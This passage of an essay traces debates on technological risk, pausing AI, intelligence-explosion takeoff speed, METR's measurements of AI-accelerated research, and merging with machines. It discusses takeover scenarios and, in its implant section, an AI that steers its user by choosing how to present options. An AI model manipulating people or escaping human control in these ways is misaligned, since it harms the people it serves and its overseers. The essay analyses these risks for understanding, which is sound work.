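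The race also turned out differently. By late 2026 nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine, whereas AI has come much closer to his schedule. If his supporters had finished a seed AI in 2010, they would have taken the risks of haste to beat a technology that still doesn't exist. People who argue for speed often accept a known danger to avoid a worse but more speculative one, so their arguments are only as good as their forecast of the worse danger.

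### Does the order matter more than the speed?

Bostrom proposed a policy between stopping research and hastening it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with great commercial potential, but that people might still affect which technologies came first. His policy, differential technological development, was to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. In biology, for example, governments could fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and better disease detection, and hold back work that helps people make weapons.

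Developing defences before weapons avoids the main objection to Joy's proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to stop a technology for ever. If a defence will take ten years to build and the weapon would otherwise arrive in eight, delaying the weapon by two years is enough. One country can also do this alone, since a better vaccine is useful even if other countries do nothing. But it is hard to tell attack from defence, as Merkle's silence at Stanford suggested. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. In such cases, giving defenders the program first may be more practical than deciding which side it favours.

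Bostrom's approach sometimes favored speed. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence, which nanotechnology would not help them control. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but did not explain in that phrase how to choose between care and speed when they conflict.

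Bostrom answered that question in *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year. He began with a seemingly very strong argument for speed. If people or their descendants could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, they could support so many people that each second of delay loses the chance of more than 100 trillion lives, even on a cautious estimate. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, might therefore seem to have a duty to hurry.

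The galaxies will last for billions of years. If each of a billion future years has about equal value, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed.

This result depends on counting people who might never exist. Bostrom accepted that speed matters much more to someone who counts only people already alive, because they will die if they wait too long. In 2000 about 0.9% of the world's population died each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end death at once and an unsafe one would kill everybody. For people alive then, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an unsafe superintelligence by more than 0.9 percentage points. On Bostrom's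 utilitarian view, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

| Who counts | What a year's delay costs | Reduction in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| People alive in 2000 | About 0.9% of them die | 0.9 percentage points |
| Everyone who could live in the next billion years | One billionth of the future | 0.0000001 percentage points |

So the deaths that More and Yudkowsky invoked are a reason to hurry, but a limited one. They would not justify skipping a year of safety work that reduced the risk from, say, 10% to 8%, though they could justify refusing a twenty-year delay that achieved no more than that. In either case people need to know how dangerous the technology is and whether they would use the extra time to make it safer.

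### The dispute in 2026

More and Yudkowsky resumed their argument on 9 January 2026, in an online debate with two other veterans of the Extropians list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer says he is firmly in favour of AI, More made much the same case as in 2000. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help, so people should also count the risk of not using it. Other speakers favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, and some hoped for a "technological immune system" like the one Moravec had described at Stanford.

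In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that coercion would drive the key technologies into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists. He later changed sides, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die, because nobody understands what goes on inside the systems. He wanted a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would consider the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

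More and Yudkowsky now disagree largely about probability. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, More's concern for the living is a strong reason to wait, provided that waiting makes the AI safer. If the risk is well below 1%, more living people would die during a delay of over a year than the delay could save. More's old objection that a halt cannot work also needs reconsidering, because AI is in some ways easier to control than the technologies Joy feared. Joy thought that people would need only knowledge to use GNR, but training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could find such data centres much more easily than a laboratory in a basement.

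This advantage may not last. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 of the same chips in five years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limits as methods improved, or restrict the research that improves them. Restricting the research is close to relinquishment in Joy's sense, because it limits what people may learn.

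Public appeals have become more ambitious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

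The signatories are closer to Kurzweil than to Joy, since they would ban one product and not the whole field of AI. But the boundary is harder to draw than with a mirror bacterium, because companies approach superintelligence by improving systems they already sell, and nobody knows in advance which improvement will go too far. Merkle's point about research also applies here. Scientists can hardly agree that a superintelligence would be safe unless they study systems close to it, and building those systems brings the prohibited one nearer.

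The clearest example of slowing down so far is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue, and Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable AI.

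In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly ten hours for each week of waiting. Such a small effect fits Vinge's argument from competition, since only one company is slowing down. But if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its own model more reliable and harder to steal, the delay is useful even if no competitor waits.

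## How fast would machine intelligence rise, and would there be time to steer it?

A six-week delay matters more the faster machines go from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence. If that takes three months, a six-week pause partway through would give people half as much time again, whereas over thirty years it would make almost no difference.

In a soft takeoff, people would have time to correct mistakes. If a machine did some damage, investigators could find the cause, engineers could fix it and a parliament could pass a law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force more than three years later, in August 2024. Lawmakers working at that pace could guide a takeoff that lasted decades. If it lasted a week, they would have no time to act, and people would have to rely on whatever they had settled beforehand, above all the aims the builders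 had given the machine.

Speed also determines how much a lead matters. A project six months behind the leader would be nearly level with it in a takeoff that lasts twenty years, but if takeoff lasts a week, the leader would finish before the other project's takeoff began. The choices of the leader's builders may then matter more than everyone else's.

### Good's argument in six steps

The case for a fast rise starts from Good's 1965 argument, which is easier to test as a list:

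1. People will build a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. That better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.
5. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so improvements come faster and faster.
6. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

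The argument depends most on the fifth step, which Good left out. He said that once machines could design better machines, an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an endless series of improvements can add up to only a small gain. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. No machine in the series would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

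A more intelligent designer works faster, but the next improvement may be harder to find because earlier designers have already made the obvious ones. Progress speeds up only if the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The example of computing speed becoming infinite after four years comes from "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. In the example, computers take over the research that makes computers faster.

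Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling of computer speed needs the same amount of work. If each doubling needs twice the work of the last, the faster computers will take just as long to finish it. If it needs three times the work, each doubling will take longer than the one before.

| | Same work each time | Twice the work each time | Three times the work each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
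| Second | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Third | 6 months | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 3 months | 2 years | 6.75 years |
| Ten doublings in total | Just under 4 years | 20 years | About 227 years |

The equation dI/dt = kI^p covers all three cases. Here I is the machines' intelligence, k sets the overall pace, and p is how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

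As with the growth of knowledge in Kurzweil's model, growth is exponential if p is exactly 1. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and I reaches infinity at a definite date unless physical limits stop it.

If each doubling needs w times the work of the last, then p = 2 − log₂w. The three columns of the table have a p of 2, 1 and about 0.42. An explosion can therefore happen even if each doubling takes more work than the last. If the work grows by half each time, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years.

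A p above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff. If p is 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, intelligence would still take about thirty years to become infinite. If p is 1 but intelligence doubles every week, machines become a thousand times more intelligent in ten weeks.

In the first column of the table, the first five doublings take almost all of the four years, and the last five take about six weeks. People who waited for dramatic change before reacting would have missed nearly all of their time to act.

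### Hanson and his guests in 1998

Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity was the first sustained attack on the missing premise. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) asked each guest for up to 1,500 words. He invited Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them was among the thirteen who commented. The main contributors included Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, the novelist David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Anders Sandberg.

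Hanson began his comment with the problem of diminishing returns. He imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. The engineer's intelligence explodes only if the task gets no harder as the engineer improves, and he thought it would get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schooling eventually adds less and less to what they can do. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but their design tasks had also become harder, so Moore's Law had not sped up.

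Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from faster growth. If calculation made up a tenth of the cost of everything and suddenly became free, the same budget would buy about 11% more, but only once. He wrote that economists' studies of growth gave little support to a simple link between intelligence or computing speed and the growth rate. In a post to the list, he added that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

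The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson replied that even if total computing power determined the pace and kept growing at its present rate, it would double only about every two years.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) divided economic growth into a slow mode, limited by how willing people are to save for the future, and a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth. He thought historical trends pointed to a change to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

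Chip design did get harder, as Hanson said, but not fast enough to rule out Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion. Hanson had asked the list whether anyone had figures on how many people worked on computer hardware. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more work than the last. If computers had done all the research, and had done it faster in proportion to their speed, p would have been about 1.8.

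Faster chips did not make the human researchers think faster, so no explosion happened. Even with machine researchers, some work would not speed up, such as the experiments that More thought any superintelligence would need. If a tenth of the original two years is spent waiting for results, and greater intelligence cannot shorten that wait, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. The last five doublings in the first column of the table then take thirteen months instead of six weeks, and speed never becomes infinite.

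Other contributors questioned whether speed was the right thing to measure. Alexander Chislenko, a computer scientist, wrote that if people could model a small insect today and had computers a million times faster in forty years, they would just have "a lot of very fast insects". Yudkowsky agreed that his doubling example was only an illustration, but he thought it understated the case because it included only faster thought, not better thought. He told Hanson that the debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge, but the discussion ended without one.

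### Before anyone could panic, or over sixteen years?

During that discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that with computers equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. In August 1999 someone on the Extropians list wrote that surviving the Singularity meant crossing "a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that all it would take was a worldwide computer network, some freely available code for a seed AI, and a poorly secured laboratory belonging to Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. It would be over "before anyone has time to panic", he wrote, or at least "that's the idea".

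This scenario depends on the laboratory, which would let the AI make its own machinery within hours. Without it, the AI would need chips from ordinary factories, which take years to build and need about three months to make each batch. The scenario therefore relies on the same mistaken forecast about nanotechnology that made Yudkowsky want to hurry.

Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns is a theory of smooth growth, expected a much more gradual rise. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. He accepted the logic of an intelligence explosion but thought it would take time, since a machine with human-level intelligence would have human limits. He wrote that a hundred people picked from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence.

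More had made a similar point in 1998, when he observed that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to produce anything smarter. But a company that had built a machine as good as its best AI researcher could run as many copies as it had computers for, day and night, whereas training another human researcher takes more than twenty years. The copies would still have to share the computers they needed for experiments, so a hundred thousand of them might not do a hundred thousand times the work.

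### What the 2008 debate added

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. By then Hanson's position was almost as dramatic as Yudkowsky's. He estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. If another change of the same size came, perhaps when people learned to copy human brains into computers, the economy might double in weeks or months.

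Yudkowsky and Hanson now disagreed mainly about whether growth would be local. Yudkowsky thought a single project could find a few deep insights, let its AI rewrite itself, and pass the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. They called this "foom". Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of a vast number of small pieces of knowledge, which many firms would develop, copy and sell to one another. Britain industrialised first and grew rich, but other countries soon copied it. Hanson expected the first builders of intelligent machines likewise to do well without taking over the world.

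This distinction matters more for steering than speed does. If a whole economy grows together, even very quickly, its members can still trade, make contracts and enforce laws against one another. Nobody can enforce anything against a machine that has outgrown everyone else, so its aims determine what happens.

They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson distrusted theories about unprecedented events unless the same ideas had explained past events, so he reasoned from the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky replied that people had improved their tools and knowledge during both, but their brains had stayed much the same. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself would remove that limit, so economic history would be a poor guide to its progress. He preferred evidence from evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people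 went to the Moon, and natural selection did not take longer and longer to produce each advance.

This is a good reason to doubt that economic history settles p, but it does not show that p is above 1. Natural selection took millions of years to produce the human brain, and it was not designing itself. Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Good's argument needed a premise about the size of this gain but did not include one. A volume collecting the debate reprints the paper, along with the transcript of a live rematch in 2011.

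So far, AI has developed less locally than Yudkowsky expected. Several companies have stayed fairly close to one another in capability, and methods that work at one soon appear at the others. This partly favours Hanson, but the debate was about what would happen once AI did most of the research, and that was only beginning to be testable in 2026.

### Tasks that take people a day

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

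Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In METR's first data, for 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A doubling time that falls by half is not enough to show that p is above 1. First, companies were also spending much more on chips and researchers, so the machines' own contribution is only part of the cause. Second, a time horizon can reach infinity without an explosion of intelligence. Someone who can do a day's work and notice their own mistakes can often do a month's work too. A model that became equally reliable would succeed at least half the time at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite even if it was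 no more intelligent than a competent engineer.

The measurements of long tasks are also rough. In January METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for such uncertainties changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that some errors could make the horizons themselves more than twice as long or less than half as long.

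Time horizons mainly concern Good's first three steps, because they show how much of the work of designing AI a machine can already do. They are less informative about judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but a good choice of research direction may take years to show results. If AI gets much faster at everything except such choices, they will delay the rest of the work.

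### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, it falls as much in one year as it previously did in about seven.

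This is the most dramatic sign of acceleration so far, but it covers less than a year at one company. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make pretraining work on a larger scale, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve is steep because the company was catching up, and it should flatten again. People who expect an intelligence explosion would predict that it will stay steep or get steeper.

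Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved greatly in that period, mostly through later training in which they learn to reason and carry out tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve but warned that it leaves out this later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models anyone can download, ability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as the ability of the best such models overall.

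Broader measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and METR's own index, have not shown the same sudden upward bend. According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, but described this as a hypothesis.

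### How much of AI research does AI do?

The evidence closest to Good's argument comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

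These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is only 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check all the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

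*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short notes begun in 2024, gives a rival explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training later. This would explain why each company sped up once, at different times, instead of both speeding up again when AI began to help with research. It fits less well with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

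Even if METR is right about the 80%, it has shown only that machines help people build better machines, which supports Good's third and fourth steps. His fifth step requires that help to keep growing faster than the work gets harder. A single doubling of the pace would also fit Hanson's one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks AI could take over its own improvement within a year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks from the published version.

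### Why p is still unknown

A test score cannot determine p because p depends on the units used to measure intelligence. If intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, p is 1, but on a logarithmic scale, like the one used for earthquakes, the same growth is a straight line and p is 0. Nobody knows whether ten points at the top of an index of AI ability represent the same amount of intelligence as ten points at the bottom.

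Economists get round this by measuring software by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of performance. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses a number called r, the growth rate of this efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency and effort both triple in a year, r is 1. Once AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips, an r above 1 is equivalent to a p above 1, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. For example, r is about 0.63 when each doubling of efficiency needs three times the work of the last.

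Davidson explains that estimates of r may be too high because some ideas help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, an improved design cuts the computing needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a small run but 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that keeps increasing the size of its runs will count the whole factor of 4 as software progress. In a software-only explosion, runs could not grow like that, because algorithms would improve faster than anyone could build computers.

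Davidson guesses that the correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In another example, the correction reduces a threefold gain to a 2.5-fold gain. That would lower r by about a sixth, which wouldn't matter if r were 2 but would make an explosion fizzle out if r were 1.1. He asks AI companies to publish what their newest algorithms achieve with the previous year's computing power, which would show how large the correction is.

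Until they do, people have to look for warning signs without knowing how much time they would have to act on them. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons would have doubled between those two dates.

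## Would merging with machines keep people in charge?

A fast takeoff is dangerous mainly because machines could outgrow the people trying to steer them. Some participants in the debate thought people might avoid this by growing along with the machines. If people became the superintelligence, through implants or a direct brain-computer link, there would be no separate machine to control.

### Vinge's easier road

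Vinge thought intelligence amplification would probably be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. Amplification starts with a mind that already works, so nobody has to work out what a mind is and then make one from nothing, as they would to build an AI. He thought amplification was already under way, mostly unnoticed. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

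Most of the projects he proposed needed only ordinary computer science. He wanted programs that drew on human intuition to solve problems usually left to machines, and advice software that also took guidance from its users. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer. He thought the Internet, which already connected millions of people, might bring on the Singularity first.

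Other projects involved surgery. A brain link that carried even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who would otherwise have to choose words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the electrodes.

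Chess players took up the idea of teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But the advantage of amplification in chess was temporary. The programs kept improving, and the best ones now gain little, if anything, from a human partner.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but ended up unsure. A reviewer of his draft pointed out that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, even though losers today can often copy the winners or join them. Vinge wrote that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He recommended amplification because it might give people more options, but didn't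 promise that it was safe.

### "It will be us"

Kurzweil relied on amplification much more heavily. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected robots the size of blood cells to enter people's bodies and brains, where they would keep people healthy, connect brains over the Internet and greatly expand intelligence. He expected the machine part of a person's intelligence to double in capability every year while the biological part stayed about the same, so the machine part would make up most of it by the 2030s.

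He did not think any purely technical safeguard could contain a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's measures. He put his hopes in the merger, in which people would carry AI inside their bodies and brains and it would reflect their values "because it will be us". He conceded that the strategy was vague and not foolproof.

His argument needs three premises:

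1. People who merge with machines can keep pace with AI that remains separate.
2. Their values survive the merger.
3. Those values are good enough to guide far greater power.

### Could enhanced people keep up?

Yudkowsky expected separate AI to arrive first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he guessed that AI and headbands linking minds to computers would both arrive in 2020 at the pace of the time, but that people whose brains had been modified in childhood would not contribute until 2030.

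By 2006 Yudkowsky had a fuller argument. To copy a brain into a computer and then improve it, engineers would need a machine much more powerful than the brain, and they would need to understand in detail how the brain produces intelligence. Anyone who had both could probably have built an AI already. Brains also tolerate little tampering, since a change in the balance of their chemicals can bring on schizophrenia. Yudkowsky concluded that building an AI would be easier than upgrading a brain, just as building a Boeing 747 from scratch would be easier than enlarging a bird or grafting jet engines onto it.

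Vinge thought building on human brains would save effort because they already work, while Yudkowsky thought they would be hard to improve because nobody understood them. The history of AI supports Yudkowsky. Engineers have built programs that write software and prove theorems, even though neuroscientists still cannot explain in detail how a brain stores a belief.

Kurzweil could answer that merged people do not have to race against AI, because the AI is part of them and they benefit whenever it improves. But by his own figures, the brain would be the slow part of a merged person. He estimated that connections between neurons perform about 200 operations a second, at least a million times slower than electronics. Suppose the machine part of a person thinks a million times faster than the brain and has to wait one second for the brain to approve a decision. An equally fast rival machine that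 needs no approval could use that second to do as much thinking as a brain does in nearly twelve days. The competitive pressure Vinge described would then lead people to approve fewer and fewer decisions themselves.

### Would they still be themselves?

Joy doubted that people downloaded into their technology would still be themselves "or even human". He expected that life as a robot would probably have nothing recognisably human about it.

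Kurzweil said that whether people who merge with machines would still be human depends on the definition. Some people define humans by their limitations, but he preferred to define them as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations and succeeds. By that definition, enhanced people would remain human whatever else they came to want. But a conqueror also goes beyond his limitations, so the definition does not show that kindness or affection would survive.

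Both men imagined people replacing themselves with technology bit by bit. A gradual change is easier to accept, but it may change a person just as much as a sudden one. Vinge saw this problem even in the best future he could imagine. He wrote that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop", so it would have to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the soul it had once been.

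People can change their values and still be in charge of their lives. Adults don't want what they wanted at six, and few of them regret it. The cause of the change matters more, as does whether the person could understand and refuse it.

### An implant that does 99% of the thinking

Suppose a woman has an implant that does as much thinking as her brain. If the implant doubles in power every year and her brain stays the same, it will do two-thirds of her thinking after one year and more than 99% after seven. Would she still be the one deciding how to vote or whether to change jobs?

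The percentage alone doesn't show who is in control. A large part of the human cortex processes vision, but nobody thinks that vision controls the person. The head of a large company does much less than 1% of the company's thinking and can still set its direction. The woman is in control, as Chin and colleagues define it, if she chooses her goals, the implant finds ways to reach them, and she can tell whether it has succeeded.

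However, an implant that capable would probably also choose which possibilities to show her. It could predict how she would react and present each one in the way she was most likely to accept. If its suggestions felt like her own thoughts, she could not tell what she would have decided without it. She might approve almost everything it proposed and still feel free.

She could switch the implant off for a day each month and review what she had done. She could probably still tell whether she was happy and on good terms with her friends. But with only her brain, she might not understand the contracts she had signed or the policies she had voted for. She might also dread losing nearly all of her intelligence, even for a day. She would then be much like Kaczynski's society, which depends too heavily on its machines to turn them off.

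Kurzweil's rule about greater and lesser intelligence also applies to her and her implant. If the implant had aims of its own, her brain would be the lesser intelligence trying to restrain it. Whether she stays in charge therefore depends largely on what aims the designers gave the implant and whether it keeps them. Kurzweil offered the merger as a way to get human values into AI, but it is safe only if someone has already made the AI respect those values.

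The manufacturer of the woman's implant might also have some control, because a company that could update the implant might be able to change what she wanted. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that some patients could already download new software to their neural implants from outside the body. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" (quoted in Human Life Review). The cloud consists of data centres, most of them owned by companies, so the woman might be renting most of her mind and could lose that part if she missed a payment.

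### Which people would be in charge?

Even if the implant works perfectly and the woman keeps all her values, the result may be good for her and bad for everyone else. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) replied to Kurzweil that the values of some humans "have led to much misery for other humans". He thought that if a few people became radically more intelligent than the rest and kept their competitive instincts, the vast majority might not want the resulting society.

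Kurzweil saw human values as the safeguard, but Hibbard considered them part of the danger and saw an advantage in machines that stay separate from people. He argued in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that people have to accept the competitive motives that humans evolved with but can design the motives of machines.

Hibbard's alternative works only if somebody knows how to design a machine's motives, which AI developers in late 2026 can do only imperfectly. Human values also have an advantage he did not mention, which is that even a tyrant usually wants some people to stay alive, if only to serve him, while a machine with badly chosen aims might have no use for anyone. Human values could therefore be enough to prevent extinction but not oppression.

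On inequality, Kurzweil gave much the same answer he had given Lanier, that new technologies soon become cheap, but he added dates. He said that in 2005 a technology took about a decade to go from expensive and unreliable to good and almost free, and he expected this to take five years by 2015 and two or three by 2025.

His figures imply a smaller but still large gap. If implants double in capability every year, people who get them ten years late have about a thousandth of the capability of people with the newest model, and people who get them three years late have an eighth. A three-year delay matters more with intelligence than with phones, which still make calls when they are old, because people negotiate and compete with one another, and someone with an eighth of the capability may lose every time.

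Merging with machines could also widen the gap in intelligence between rich and poor. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard described a feedback loop in which wealth buys a larger brain and a larger brain brings more wealth. Cheaper computing would not break the loop, because the rich could still buy more than others. An English speaker today can learn French, but Hibbard expected the most intelligent to speak languages that others could never learn. Most people would then have no part in social decisions.

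Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, argued that laws and morals rest on assumptions about people that these technologies will change. One person, one vote, for example, is easier to defend when all voters can follow the debate. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate machine intelligence before such differences in intelligence appeared. Without such regulation, a successful merger might produce the small elite that Kaczynski feared, and its members would be more intelligent as well as more powerful.

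### Implants and AI in 2026

Kurzweil still expects the merger. According to the publisher's summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold. If the connection comes as late as 2045, people could spend ten years or more alongside a separate superintelligence before they could join it, and they would have to get its aims right without the merger's help.

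Brain implants have made progress, mainly by restoring abilities that patients had lost. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let women who had lost intelligible speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. At about five bits a letter, the faster implant carried roughly 40 bits a second, less than half the 100 bits a second that Vinge had thought, thirty years earlier, would be very useful to stroke patients. Meanwhile, AI systems separate from the brain have gone from struggling with a simple conversation to completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

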